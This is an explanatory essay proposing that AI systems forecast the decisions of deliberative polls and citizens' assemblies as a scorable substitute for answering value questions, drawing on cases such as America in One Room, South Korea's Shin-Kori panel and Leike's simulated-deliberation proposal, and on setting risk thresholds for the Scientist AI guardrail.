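# Forecasting the decisions of deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies as a checkable substitute for value answers

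## Why forecast a deliberative verdict instead of asking for the right answer

AI systems in everyday use have to respond to value questions, on which reasonable people with the same information still disagree because they care about different things. If a user asks a chatbot whether abortion is wrong, the chatbot has to either give an opinion or find a way to avoid giving one. At present, the company that trained the model usually decides in advance which it should do. One proposed improvement is for developers to ask the model to forecast what a representative group of citizens would decide after learning about the matter and discussing it, instead of asking which response is right. Every so often, developers would convene such a group to check the forecast.

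A forecast can be scored once the outcome is known, but a value answer has no observable outcome to score it against. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.7 to rain in Oslo on 1 March. To score the forecast, an examiner records 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not, then squares the difference between that number and the forecast. The penalty is 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Over many forecasts, the penalties separate good forecasters from bad ones. The examiner cannot score the claim "the chatbot should decline to give its own view on abortion" this way, because no observation settles whether to record a 1 or a 0. User ratings would show only whether users liked the answer, and a survey of moral philosophers would show only what they believe, even if they all agreed. Even if the question has a true answer, as moral realists hold, an examiner cannot mark against it when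 no observation reveals it.

The statement "A citizens' assembly run under protocol P would recommend that the chatbot decline" can be checked by convening the assembly, following P, and recording 1 if it recommends declining and 0 if it doesn't. The protocol is the written rules for who sits on the assembly, what they read, how they discuss, and how the organisers count the result. The recorded result is the assembly's verdict. Whether the assembly would recommend declining is a proxy question, meaning a question about what a specified body would decide, used in place of the question of what is right. If nobody convenes the assembly, the forecast goes unchecked, but a forecaster who cannot tell in advance which assemblies will meet has reason to take equal care over all of them. Two assemblies that follow the same protocol may also decide differently, in which case the best possible forecast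 is a probability of something like 0.6, and even a perfect forecaster will sometimes look wrong.

### The bodies whose verdicts are at issue

*How Bioethicists Can Contribute to Democratic Deliberation* (2026) uses "mini-public" as the umbrella term for juries, panels and assemblies of about ten to several hundred people, whom organisers select at random to represent the wider population. Members must hear evidence and discuss it before they reach conclusions, which is how the OECD distinguishes deliberation from "opinion giving" at a town hall meeting or online. Selection usually has two stages. A public authority invites a very large number of people chosen by lot, and a second lottery among those who volunteer produces a group that broadly matches the public. People who would never volunteer drop out between the two draws, so the group matches the public on the characteristics that organisers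 balance but may not on others. In the OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, Chwalisz counted 289 such processes, with 763 separate panels, in data collected up to October 2019, and concluded that they suit policy dilemmas driven by values.

A deliberative poll is a mini-public that answers the same survey twice. James Fishkin, now at Stanford, devised the format in 1988. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* describes how pollsters first survey a random sample, then invite its members to spend a weekend together. Participants receive balanced briefing papers, talk in small groups under trained moderators, and put their groups' questions to competing experts and politicians. They then answer the original survey again. Attendance has typically ranged from about 200 to 466 people. Participants don't have to agree, and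 the verdict is a distribution of their individual opinions. In a South Korean poll of August 2011, support for continuing humanitarian aid to the North regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43 to 78 percent, while support for South Korea having nuclear weapons fell from 53 to 34 percent. The lab, which runs the polls, presents such changes as the conclusions the public would reach if it had the chance to learn and take part. The before-and-after figures are observed, but the claim about the wider public is extrapolated from one sample and one set of briefing papers.

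A citizens' assembly is smaller than a deliberative poll, takes far longer and has to produce collective recommendations. In the OECD's comparison of models, Česnulaitytė gives an average of 90 members and 18.8 days of meetings, spread over 47 weeks, after which the members issue detailed recommendations. They look for a proposal that most of them can accept, and vote along the way or when they cannot agree. In 2004 an assembly in British Columbia proposed that the province replace its first-past-the-post elections with a single transferable vote. Ontario modelled its own assembly on that one, and in May 2007 the members voted 94 to 8 for a mixed member proportional system. A forecaster could have predicted either verdict in advance and then checked the prediction against the result. Since the two assemblies chose different systems, a claim about what "citizens" would decide should specify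 which citizens and under what rules.

### A predictor that only predicts

Any model that gives probabilities for a verdict before it is known can serve as the predictor, including a simple statistical one. The Scientist AI, a design that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others are developing, now at the research organisation LawZero, fits the proxy question most closely. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed it as an alternative to AI agents, which pursue goals. It has two parts, a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that answers questions with probabilities. One intended use is as a guardrail that estimates the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the risk exceeds "our risk tolerances". How much risk to tolerate is a value question that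 the estimate of harm doesn't answer.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version of the predictor. It takes a statement y and a context x and returns a number Q(y | x), which approximates a Bayesian posterior, the probability of y given x after a broad set of starting assumptions has been updated on a fixed body of data. Training never rewards the predictor for the real-world effects of its answers, so it has no incentive to favor one outcome over another. The predictor handles only statements that are true or false. "Red is the best color" does not qualify, but adding context can turn it into a claim about a person that does, such as "Yoshua prefers the color red over others."

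The designers apply the same care to the training data, in a step they call contextualisation. Ordinary text mixes facts with people's claims, and a model that learns from it directly may come to repeat whatever people say often. The Scientist AI would instead learn from records that name the speaker. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, points out that a record of Ptolemy writing that the Sun revolves around the Earth is true, even though his claim is false. The predictor then treats the claim inside the record as a hypothesis and assigns it a probability, using all the other evidence it has.

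This works well for astronomy, where other evidence bears on the hypothesis, but it is much less clear what evidence would bear on "torture is wrong". Bengio and colleagues answer the objection that their method must assume some contested theory of ethics by saying that everyone can accept a record of the form "A said that torture is wrong", whatever they think of the claim within it. They acknowledge that even if the claim itself has a truth value, their system has "no guarantee of convergence to the moral truth". They also argue that, with enough computation, the predictor's probabilities approach the posterior on observable statements, but for unobservable ones they argue only that it can tell correctly whether the posterior lies within a given range. A value question put directly to such a predictor therefore either fails the test for a valid statement or gets an answer with little support,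 whereas the verdict of an assembly that is going to meet is an ordinary observable event.

The system is unfinished. The 2026 paper sets out requirements for contextualisation but no finished algorithm, and its guarantees depend on assumptions that nobody has yet tested at scale. A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. Assembly members who read that they will probably recommend X may lean towards X, or against it out of irritation. The designers handle this by having the predictor treat its own published answer as one of the things that can affect the outcome. A cruder remedy is for the assembly's organisers to keep the forecast sealed until the vote.

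### Leike's simulated deliberative democracy

In a March 2023 blog post, *A proposal for importing society's values*, Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, suggested training a language model to imitate citizens deliberating. He distinguished fitting an AI system to the person using it from deciding what every user's system may do and how it behaves by default. The second task requires finding out what the group wants. He wrote that technology companies were mostly making these decisions alone, and that commercial incentives might end up determining them if nothing changed.

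The work starts with a collection of value questions. Paid reviewers flag chatbot conversations that touch on politically or culturally sensitive subjects, fall into grey areas of the content policy, or depend on a default that people might dispute. The collection excludes mathematics and plain questions of fact.

Next, people from varied backgrounds would deliberate on these questions while the developers record them. Leike wanted the AI to do as much of the intellectual work as possible and the humans to supply the values, so an AI assistant would write a neutral, encyclopedia-style briefing and answer factual questions. The participants would read, argue with one another, look for compromises and explain how they decided. Each would also write a page or two about the experiences, politics and moral convictions that shape their views, because demographic labels alone predict opinion poorly,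 since people of the same age, sex and income often disagree.

The developers then fine-tune a language model on the recordings so that, given someone's background, it learns to deliberate as that person did. To answer a new question, many copies of the model, each with a different background, debate it, and a final procedure turns the debate into an answer. Leike left that procedure open. The copies could talk until they reach a compromise. They could also hold a ranked vote, which tends to go against minorities with strong feelings, or use quadratic voting, which lets people put more weight on the matters they care about most. Quadratic voting is hard to run among real people because they have an incentive to trade votes, but a simulation can forbid such trades. Leike also wanted developers to rerun each debate with different participants to see how far the answer depends on who takes part.

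For example, he imagined a button beside each ChatGPT answer that a user could press to object to it. This would start a simulated mini-public on whether the answer was appropriate. The user could read the whole debate or join in. If the simulated citizens sided against the answer, the case could go to human reviewers and then be used in training.

Leike proposed simulating mini-publics instead of convening real ones because of scale. A reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes weeks or months, while a deployed AI system faces millions of value questions. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, a blog post that summarises the scheme, supposes that an AI might request a mini-public's ruling several times in one chat session. Leike explicitly described the simulation as a much cheaper approximation to democratic processes, not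 a replacement for them, and said that important decisions should always involve people.

Leike considered three ways to measure how good the approximation is. Developers could test how well the model predicts the wording of deliberations it has not seen, but that mostly rewards guessing people's phrasing, and he thought it was not very informative. They could ask the original participants how faithfully the model represents them, which at least tracks whether people feel represented. Or they could compare the simulated decision with that of a real mini-public on the same question. He wrote that this last measure comes closest to what matters, but it is the most expensive because somebody has to hold the real deliberation. He still called for continually checking some results against real people, to detect whether the model drifts on unfamiliar questions. These checks work only if the backgrounds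 in the simulation belong to actual people who could come and deliberate.

The forecasting proposal makes this third measure the target. It scores only the decision, so a predictor doesn't have to simulate a debate, and a realistic simulation earns no credit if it predicts the wrong decision. This matters because Leike himself doubted that the language models of 2023 could reproduce how people change their minds during a discussion. Researchers have since tested simulated participants against real deliberative polls.

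### Current opinion, considered opinion and the right answer

A forecast about a value question could describe what people think now, what they would decide after deliberating, or what is right. The Stanford lab's polls show how far the first two can differ. At the start of a British deliberative poll in January 2010, 60 percent of participants wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union; by the end, 45 percent did. A predictor based only on ordinary opinion polls would have wrongly predicted a majority for the referendum. It would have correctly predicted a majority for scrapping the government's national identity card plan, because support for scrapping it grew from 62 to 72 percent. Confusing current with considered opinion can therefore go unnoticed for a long time, especially if the test questions are ones on which people seldom change sides.

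The distance between considered opinion and the right answer is harder to measure, because we have no agreed way to check the right answer, which is why the proxy was attractive. Still, some evidence suggests that the distance is sometimes large. In a 2007 deliberative poll in Sofia on policy towards the Roma, support for separate Roma neighbourhoods fell from 43 to 21 percent, while agreement among the same participants that Roma neighbourhoods "breed crime and disease that affect everyone" rose from 60 to 69 percent. Few people will think that both changes were moral progress. In *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?*, Hutton Ferris and Kniess (2026) distinguish the justice of a decision from its legitimacy, which is roughly whether those who lose by it have reason to accept the authority of whoever made it. They find no evidence so far that assemblies reliably improve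 outcomes. One of their examples is a public consultation in Oregon in the late 1980s, not a citizens' assembly, which ranked vasectomies above hip replacements. An accurate forecast of that ranking would have been a poor guide to health care, and the same could be true of an accurate forecast of an assembly's decision.

Imagining better deliberators might narrow the distance, but forecasts can only be checked against panels that someone can convene. Leike's subtitle presents his scheme as a step towards coherent extrapolated volition, an ideal that Yudkowsky's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes as, roughly, what existing humans would want an advanced AI to do if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it does and understood themselves perfectly. Nobody can convene a panel of such people. Leike had the more modest aim of representing the values people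 hold today and recording new deliberations as those values change. An organiser can arrange a weekend of briefings, or nineteen days of them, although this idealises the public only a little.

*AI Safety* (2026) explains that when a company states that its product is safe, the Scientist AI records that the company made the statement and leaves open whether the product is safe. An assembly's recommendation should be treated the same way. Suppose ninety citizens recommend that chatbots decline to give opinions on abortion. That they recommended it is a fact, and a forecaster who gave that outcome an 80 percent chance deserves credit, but whether chatbots should decline remains as open as before.

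## Choosing the deliberative body whose decision will be forecast

An examiner must be able to mark a forecast against the body's result, and mini-publics differ a good deal in how easy they make this. A deliberative poll produces numerical answers to questions that its organisers fix in advance, whereas a citizens' assembly produces a document, and its members often write much of it. Either body can meet online, which saves on travel and hotels, and some online polls use software instead of human moderators.

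Numerical poll results are easy to score. If participants rate a proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour), a forecaster can predict the average rating, and the examiner measures the error in points. The forecaster can instead give a probability that the average will end above 5, and the examiner squares the error, as with the forecast of rain. A weekend with 47 such questions yields 47 scored forecasts, but they aren't independent tests, because a group that becomes more supportive of one climate policy will usually become more supportive of others.

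### Why drafted recommendations are harder to forecast

In October 2019 France convened the Citizens' Convention for the Climate, 150 people chosen by lot to propose ways of cutting the country's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 percent from their 1990 level by 2030. The members split into thematic groups, questioned experts and drafted measures. In June 2020 they adopted 149 proposals and rejected one, which would have cut the working week to 28 hours. The votes were easy to forecast by that stage, since a prediction that every proposal would pass would have been wrong on only one out of 150. Predicting which measures the members would write was the hard part, and in October 2019 nobody had a list of them to assign probabilities to.

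Even when a forecaster guesses the right topic, the forecast can be hard to score. The convention recommended lowering the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 kilometres an hour. A forecast of "slower motorways" is clearly correct, but judges may disagree about whether "a limit of 100" or "lower limits near cities" counts. Organisers can write rules in advance for what counts as a match, but generous rules reward vague forecasts, which are the least useful to someone who has to act on them.

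Assemblies can vote on closed questions too. In April 2017, after five weekends on abortion, Ireland's Citizens' Assembly held a series of secret ballots. In one, 87 percent of members voted against keeping the constitution's abortion clause in full, and in another, 64 percent voted that abortion should be lawful without restriction as to reason. A forecaster could have put a probability on either result. But the later ballots depended on the results of the earlier ones, so some forecasts would have had to be conditional.

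Having to agree on something may also change what people decide. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, argue that participants in a deliberative poll avoid pressure to conform because they don't have to reach a group decision. An assembly that must settle on a text probably gives more weight to its persuasive members and to whoever drafts the text. But it can also come up with an option that no survey designer listed, and losing that is a real drawback of choosing the poll. For a programme that depends on many comparable forecasts, the poll is still the better place to start.

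### The steps of a deliberative poll

America in One Room, a poll held in Dallas in September 2019, shows the full procedure. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited 526 registered voters from a standing national panel that it had built by random sampling, and another 844 as a control group. Both groups answered the same questionnaire before seeing any material from the project. The questionnaire covered 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, most of which presidential candidates were discussing.

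The participants, but not the controls, then received a briefing that set out the strongest evidence-based arguments for and against each proposal. Experts with opposing views and a nonpartisan advisory committee had checked it for balance. From Thursday afternoon to Sunday lunchtime, the participants alternated between small groups and plenary sessions of ninety minutes each. The organisers randomly assigned people to groups of about 13 and kept each group together all weekend. Moderators trained to hide their own opinions worked through the arguments on both sides, and each group agreed on questions for panels of competing experts. Nobody voted in the room. Just before leaving, all but three participants confidentially answered the original questions again.

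The controls answered again at about the same time. Subtracting their change from the participants' change removes the effect of that month's news and of answering a questionnaire twice. The remaining difference is the effect of the whole weekend, including any bias in the briefing or the choice of experts. A forecaster who has read the briefing therefore has an advantage over one who knows only the topic.

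Three later polls followed the same plan online, with automated moderation:

| Poll | Topic | Deliberators | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| America in One Room, 2019 | Five national issues | 526 | 844 |
| America in One Room: Climate and Energy, 2021 | US climate policy | 962 | 661 |
| Meta Community Forum, 2022 | Safety and governance in the metaverse | 6,342 | 6,101 |
| Meta Community Forum, 2023 | Generative AI | 1,529 | 1,094 |

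Stanford researchers and Meta, the owner of Facebook, collaborated on the forums. The first forum drew people from 32 countries and the second from four.

### How often and how far opinion moves

Some of the changes in Dallas were large. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 percent. Their support for rejoining the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, rose from 23 to 62 percent. Democratic support for giving every newborn a government-funded bond fell from 62 to 21 percent, and Democratic support for a $15 minimum wage fell from 82 to 59 percent.

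These cases are striking, and a forecaster also needs the ordinary ones. Fishkin and colleagues publish before-and-after averages for the 26 proposals on which the parties were furthest apart. On these proposals, the average Democratic rating moved by about 0.7 points on the eleven-point scale and the average Republican rating by about 1.1. Of the 52 party averages, 9 crossed the midpoint between support and opposition. With the two parties weighted equally and independents left out, the combined average crossed the midpoint on 7 of the 26 proposals, or 27 percent.

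Someone who knew only this rate, and gave every proposal a 27 percent chance of changing sides, would have received an average penalty of about 0.20, which is the first target to beat. Answering 50 percent every time gives a penalty of 0.25. A predictor that scores 0.20 on similar questions has shown no understanding of deliberation, even if its explanations are plausible. The rate would be lower for most topics, because a proposal that splits the parties evenly starts with a combined average near 5, and a small shift can move it to the other side. Where 80 percent of people agree at the outset, predicting that the majority will hold is a much stronger baseline.

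The direction of movement is sometimes predictable within a topic. In the 2021 climate poll, participants' answers changed by a statistically significant amount on 66 of 72 questions, almost always towards doing more about climate change. With 962 participants, even a small shift can be statistically significant. A forecaster who guessed "towards more action" every time would have done well, but counting each correct forecast as a separate success would have greatly overstated the forecaster's skill. The same guess does not work for other topics. In Dallas, Republicans became more welcoming on all five of the divisive immigration proposals, while several expensive progressive proposals lost support among Democrats, who worried about the national debt.

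### Two South Korean panels that started level

In June 2017 South Korea's new president, Moon Jae-in, who had promised to phase out nuclear power, suspended work on two half-built reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, and let a public panel decide whether to finish them. VnExpress' *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors* describes four surveys, beginning with telephone interviews of 20,006 people. A panel of 471 studied the question for a month and met for three days in October. Ordinary opinion polls were little help in predicting the result. Lim's (2017) *Public opinion split over proposed shutdown of two nuclear reactors* reported a divided public three weeks before the panel met. The panel chose to resume construction by 59.5 to 40.5 percent, a wider margin than many had expected, according to Jung's (2017) *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project*. Moon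 accepted the decision and asked supporters of his election pledge to do the same, according to World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*.

The panel's own first survey would have been a far better guide, since a forecast of no change from it would have missed the final result by about two points. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), which tests AI personas against this poll, takes its figures from the official committee's report. Among panel members who chose a side, 57.0 percent favored resuming at the start, 59.3 percent after the study materials and presentations, and 59.2 percent after the three-day session.

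The committee's chairman gave a different impression in his statement announcing the result (Kim 2017, *신고리 5·6호기 공론화위원회 위원장 발표문*), saying that the lead for resuming had grown with every survey. Both accounts can be right, because they treat undecided members differently. Kim, Lee and Ngumo (2019), in *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation*, found that about 130 members were undecided before the three days and about 13 afterwards. If 59.3 percent of the roughly 341 members who had decided beforehand favoured resuming, that side led by about 63 people, or 13 percent of the whole panel. Afterwards, 59.2 percent of about 458 decided members gives a lead of 84 people, or 18 percent. The lead grew because the undecided members split between the two sides in about the same proportion as those who had already decided.

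The panel's final survey supports more than one figure for "the verdict". The share was 59.2 percent among those who took a side when they could still answer "undecided", and 59.5 percent when the committee made everyone choose. *Compensation to Local Residents* (Kim and Yim, 2018) gives a raw count of 275 to 196, or 58.4 percent; weighting probably explains the gap from the published 59.5. These differences would not affect a forecast of the winner, but they would matter to someone forecasting the share to within a point, so the protocol has to name the figure in advance.

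The forecaster also has to know which question will decide the matter. The same members voted to finish the reactors but favoured reducing nuclear power in general, with 53.2 percent for reducing it, 35.5 percent for keeping it at its current level and 9.7 percent for expanding it. Isozaki (2018), in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the 'Public Opinion' in South Korea*, notes that Japanese media nonetheless reported the result as a public rejection of the phase-out. In Isozaki's reading, the members wanted less nuclear power but doubted that the country could switch to renewable energy at once.

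The members' written comments were less predictable than their votes. The final survey included an open question about what the government should do to compensate the losing side. Kim and Yim sorted the answers into categories and found that concern for people living near the plants came third, after nuclear power and renewable energy. The subject had hardly featured in the month of study, when one online lecture mentioned relocation and compensation for about five seconds. The campaign against the reactors then raised the residents' plight in its closing presentation, just before members filled in the final survey. Kim and Yim, who are nuclear engineers, conclude that members gave too much weight to what they had heard last. The timing fits, but the speech may only have reminded members of something they already cared about, and there was no second panel that heard the speeches in a different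 order for comparison. Under either explanation, a forecaster working from the briefing would not have predicted this concern.

A second South Korean panel shows that initial support can be a poor guide to the final result. In 2020, residents in and around the Wolseong nuclear plant's host city considered whether to build more storage for the plant's spent fuel. Support was 58.6 percent at the first meeting, close to where the Shin-Kori panel had begun. Three weeks later, it was 81.4 percent, according to Asia Business Daily's *Wolseong Nuclear Plant Avoids Shutdown*. The two panels are not strictly comparable, since the Wolseong panel was local and its percentages include people who were unsure. Still, a forecast of no change would have been nearly perfect for Shin-Kori and more than twenty points too low for Wolseong.

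### Learning or discussion?

If people change their minds mainly because they read a good briefing, a forecaster can concentrate on the briefing. If they change their minds because of what they hear from one another, the outcome depends on who takes part, and two groups with identical materials may end up with different opinions. Fishkin and colleagues favour discussion as the explanation, citing earlier experiments in which people given only the information changed their opinions little or not at all.

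Shin-Kori appears to show the opposite. The share in favor of resuming rose by 2.3 points during the study period, then barely changed over three days of discussion. But both changes are small, and the three days brought more than a hundred undecided people to a decision. The case shows that discussion can help people make up their minds without changing the balance of opinion.

*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts from Shaping Our Future, an online deliberative poll held in 2021, in which 617 people, mostly students, talked in 116 groups. A language model rated 6,232 statements as opposed (0), neutral (1) or supportive (2), and the study compared each group's average rating with its later change of opinion. An average one unit higher went with a shift of 1.6 points towards the proposal on an eleven-point scale, and of 1.2 points among members who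 had said nothing on the topic. Support went with a larger shift when speakers backed it with examples or anecdotes, while new ideas made no detectable difference.

These results are correlations, and the poll had no control group. The briefing could have persuaded some people before the discussion, which would explain why they both spoke up for a proposal and rated it higher afterwards. The result for silent members weakens that explanation but doesn't rule it out, because they had read the same briefing. On balance, the evidence suggests that discussion matters and that a forecast based on the briefing alone will leave out part of what moves a group.

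### Opinion mixing

Individual opinions can change a lot while the average stays the same. If three people rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8 before a discussion, and 8, 5 and 2 after it, the average is still 5 and the spread is unchanged, but the strongest opponent and the strongest supporter have swapped places. Goyal and colleagues call this reshuffling "opinion mixing".

They measure it with Kendall's τ, a statistic that compares every pair of participants. A pair counts +1 if the person who gave the higher rating before deliberation also gives the higher one afterwards, and −1 if the order has reversed. τ is the average over all pairs. It equals 1 when everyone keeps the same rank, even if the whole group has moved three points to the right, and is about 0 when the rankings before and after are unrelated.

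In the 2022 Meta forum, the median τ over 71 questions was 0.248 for people who deliberated and 0.296 for the controls. In the 2023 forum, the medians over 44 questions were 0.327 and 0.385. Deliberation lowered τ on 69 of the 71 questions and 41 of the 44, so the effect is very consistent, but it is small. A τ of 0.248 means about 62 percent of pairs kept their order, and 0.296 means about 65 percent. Most of the reshuffling therefore also happened among the controls, who had only filled in the same survey twice. Some of them will have reconsidered between surveys, and others may have had no settled view and picked a slightly different number the second time.

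Goyal and colleagues interpret the extra mixing as a sign that participants engaged with the arguments instead of drifting together towards the middle. That is plausible, although the statistic cannot distinguish a considered change of mind from a confused one. Individuals are much harder to predict than totals, because opposite changes cancel in the average. A predictor can get the verdict right while being wrong about many of the participants, so an examiner interested in verdicts should score the totals.

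### Does discussion drive people apart?

A forecaster also has to decide whether opinions will spread out or draw together, and researchers have long disagreed about which to expect. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that discussion tends to push a group further in the direction it already leans, because its members mostly hear arguments for that side and because they compare themselves with those around them and shift their views to match. On this view, discussion between hostile parties might harden the views of both.

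In Dallas, the two parties' averages moved closer together on 22 of the 26 most divisive proposals. On 20 of them, the parties ended significantly closer, or on the same side, compared with the control group. Democrats' warmth towards Republicans also rose from 19 to 33 on a scale from 0 to 100, and Republicans' warmth towards Democrats rose from 20 to 35, while the control group's ratings barely changed.

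The control group matters because people who start at 0 or 10 can only move inwards, so any random change in their answers will look like moderation. Fishkin and colleagues found that participants who began at the extremes converged on all 26 proposals, and that they converged significantly more than the controls did. But the parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that had not sharply divided them at the start. Convergence under these conditions seems to be specific to entrenched party disputes, so a forecaster should not expect it on every question.

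Fishkin and colleagues attribute the result to the poll's design, which blocks both of Sunstein's mechanisms. The briefing, moderators and expert panels supply arguments that a lopsided group would not have produced, and confidential questionnaires remove the pressure to conform. Their findings are therefore compatible with Sunstein's argument, which applies best to like-minded people talking without such safeguards. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of eighty papers, of which about half reported more polarisation after deliberation and about half reported less. Such a split would be expected if the effect depends heavily on who takes part and under what rules.

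Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Two parties can move closer on average while overall opinion spreads out, for example if each party splits internally. Goyal and colleagues measured the overall spread and found no single pattern. In the 2022 forum it grew on 28 questions and shrank on 43, while among the controls it grew on only two. In the 2023 forum it grew on four and shrank on 40. A forecaster who predicts the full distribution of opinion can't assume that deliberation narrows it.

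The disagreement also matters for choosing a body, because an assembly that votes by show of hands, or lets members choose their working group, recreates some of the conditions Sunstein describes. Evidence from deliberative polls is therefore a poor guide to what such an assembly will do.

### Meeting in person or online

Testing a predictor requires many decisions, and flying several hundred people to one city for each of them is expensive. The 2021 climate poll and both Meta forums used the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which runs video discussions without a human moderator. Speakers join a queue and get 45 seconds each. The software prompts people who have been silent, intervenes when the language turns abusive, and produces a transcript almost immediately. Participants vote on whether they have covered a topic well enough to move on.

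The results so far look similar to those from in-person meetings. In the climate poll, Republicans and Democrats drew closer on many of the questions that had divided them, and 22 of the 27 most polarised questions shifted significantly relative to the controls. Participants have rated the platform at least as highly as human moderators. Both findings are encouraging, but neither shows that the two formats reach the same verdicts. The Dallas poll covered five topics in 2019 and the climate poll covered one in 2021, so comparing them can't separate the effect of automated moderation from the effects of subject and date. A direct test would randomly split one sample between the two formats and ask both halves the same questions. Until someone runs one, a forecaster should treat online and face-to-face polls as different bodies, each with its own record.

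Size is the clearest advantage of meeting online. With 6,342 participants, the sampling error on a percentage is only about one point either way. But if those participants are spread evenly over 32 countries, each country has around 200, and the error for any one country is about seven points. The organisers therefore have to decide whose verdict they want before deciding how many people they need. A developer who wants to know how Brazilians would have a chatbot answer a question about abortion will learn more from a thousand Brazilians than from six thousand people around the world.

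The forecast should also specify when the verdict will be measured. In follow-up surveys after Dallas, Fishkin and colleagues found that some effects faded while others, including an effect on voting intentions, were still visible more than a year later. Forecasting what participants will answer on Sunday afternoon is therefore different from forecasting what they will think the following spring. The Sunday answers are easier to collect because the participants are still together.

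## Writing a value question so that a deliberative body can settle it

"How much risk is acceptable?" is a poor question to forecast, because a mini-public could answer "very little" and every forecaster could claim to have predicted that. Someone first has to turn it into a proxy question with a short list of possible results.

The Scientist AI guardrail depends on an answer to a value question because it blocks any action predicted to raise the chance of a specified harm by more than a set threshold. Bengio and colleagues say people should choose both the harm and a limit on the total extra risk the system may create over time. The threshold for each action must be low enough to keep the total within that limit, because many individually acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one.

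Suppose the guardrail supervises an AI assistant that pays people's bills. The harm is that a user permanently loses at least $500. When the guardrail blocks a payment, the user has to make it by hand. Bengio and colleagues assume that doing nothing is the cautious option. This is roughly true of a payment, but a mental-health chatbot may do harm by not answering a user in distress, so its threshold would need a separate analysis.

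### Separating the facts from the choice

The choice of threshold mixes a question of fact with a question of value. The factual part is how many losses and refusals each threshold would produce, and the predictor can estimate that. The value part is how many refusals it is worth putting up with to prevent a loss, and that is for the mini-public. With invented figures, the predictor's contribution might look like this:

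| Block a payment if the chance of a loss exceeds | Payments blocked per million | Losses that still occur |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,000 | 110 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20,000 | 50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 150,000 | 10 |

The members then pick a row. Without the table, one member might vote for the strictest limit because she dreads losing money, and another because he assumes it would rarely block anything. Both votes would count the same, although his might change if he saw the figures.

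Each limit also implies a trade-off between refused payments and prevented losses. Refusing a thousand payments that each carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss prevents about one loss, so a member who chooses that limit is accepting up to a thousand refusals per loss prevented. If she chose it because she finds that trade-off acceptable, the limit can stay the same when the assistant starts handling ten times as many payments. If she chose it because 50 losses seemed tolerable, 500 may be too many, in which case the limit would have to be stricter. Organisers should find out which reason members had.

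Engineers still have to convert the chosen limit into the guardrail's units. Bengio and colleagues measure the rise in risk, compared with doing nothing, in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale a rise from one in a million to two in a million counts about the same as a rise from 10 to 18 percent, since both roughly double the odds. Most people would consider the second far worse. Because the scale measures change from a baseline, a limit of 1 in 1,000 becomes a threshold of about 4.6 for a user whose risk would otherwise be 1 in 100,000, and about 2.3 for one whose risk would otherwise be 1 in 10,000. Members should decide in plain frequencies and not be shown the logarithms.

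The factual half can contain a value judgement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if current trends continue. An assembly could use these estimates, but the study's examples of catastrophic harm are more than a million deaths and a loss of more than $100 billion, and the members should decide whether these belong in the same category.

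Ireland's Citizens' Assembly on Drugs Use (2023) shows what can happen when members vote on a value question before the relevant facts are settled. They recommended a "comprehensive health-led response" to people caught with drugs for their own use. The meaning of this recommendation depended partly on whether Irish law allows possession to become an administrative offence, which the members left parliament to find out. The assembly's press release described the result as including decriminalisation, but the explanatory text kept possession illegal and left open whether convictions would become rare or impossible. An examiner could therefore have justified marking the forecast "the assembly will recommend decriminalisation" as either right or wrong.

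### What the question has to fix

A complete proxy question settles at least eight things in advance. Here are two versions of the bill-payment question, one for each kind of body:

| | Deliberative poll | Citizens' assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults living in the United States | The same |
| Date | Final questionnaire on 14 March 2027 | Final vote by 30 June 2027 |
| Sampling | 500 people from a random-sample panel, plus controls | 100 people from a two-stage lottery |
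| Briefing | Booklet with the table of limits, approved by a named advisory group | The same booklet, plus witnesses whom members choose |
| Length | One weekend | Five weekends |
| Wording and options | "Which limit should apply?" 1 in 100; 1 in 1,000; 1 in 10,000; none of these; don't know | "We recommend a limit of 1 in 1,000 or stricter." Agree or disagree |
| Counting rule | Median among those who choose a limit | Majority of valid votes in a secret ballot |
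| Rejected framing | More than a third choose "none of these" | Members decline to vote on a number |

The last two rows are the resolution rule, which the examiner uses to mark the forecast. For the poll, the examiner ranks the participants by their choices, from loosest to strictest, and records the median participant's choice, unless too many chose "none of these". For the assembly, the examiner records "adopted", "not adopted" or "framing rejected". If the members replace the number with "as strict as is practical", the examiner records "framing rejected", however cautious the members meant to be.

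Forecasters should assign a separate probability to the body rejecting the question as badly put, because a developer would want to know if that is likely. If a rejection cancelled the question instead, forecasters who failed to predict it would not be penalized.

The date matters because verdicts become outdated. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) reused 65 questions from American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. They left out immigration and some other subjects because the relevant facts had changed since the polls. They expect many of the remaining questions to need new polls soon.

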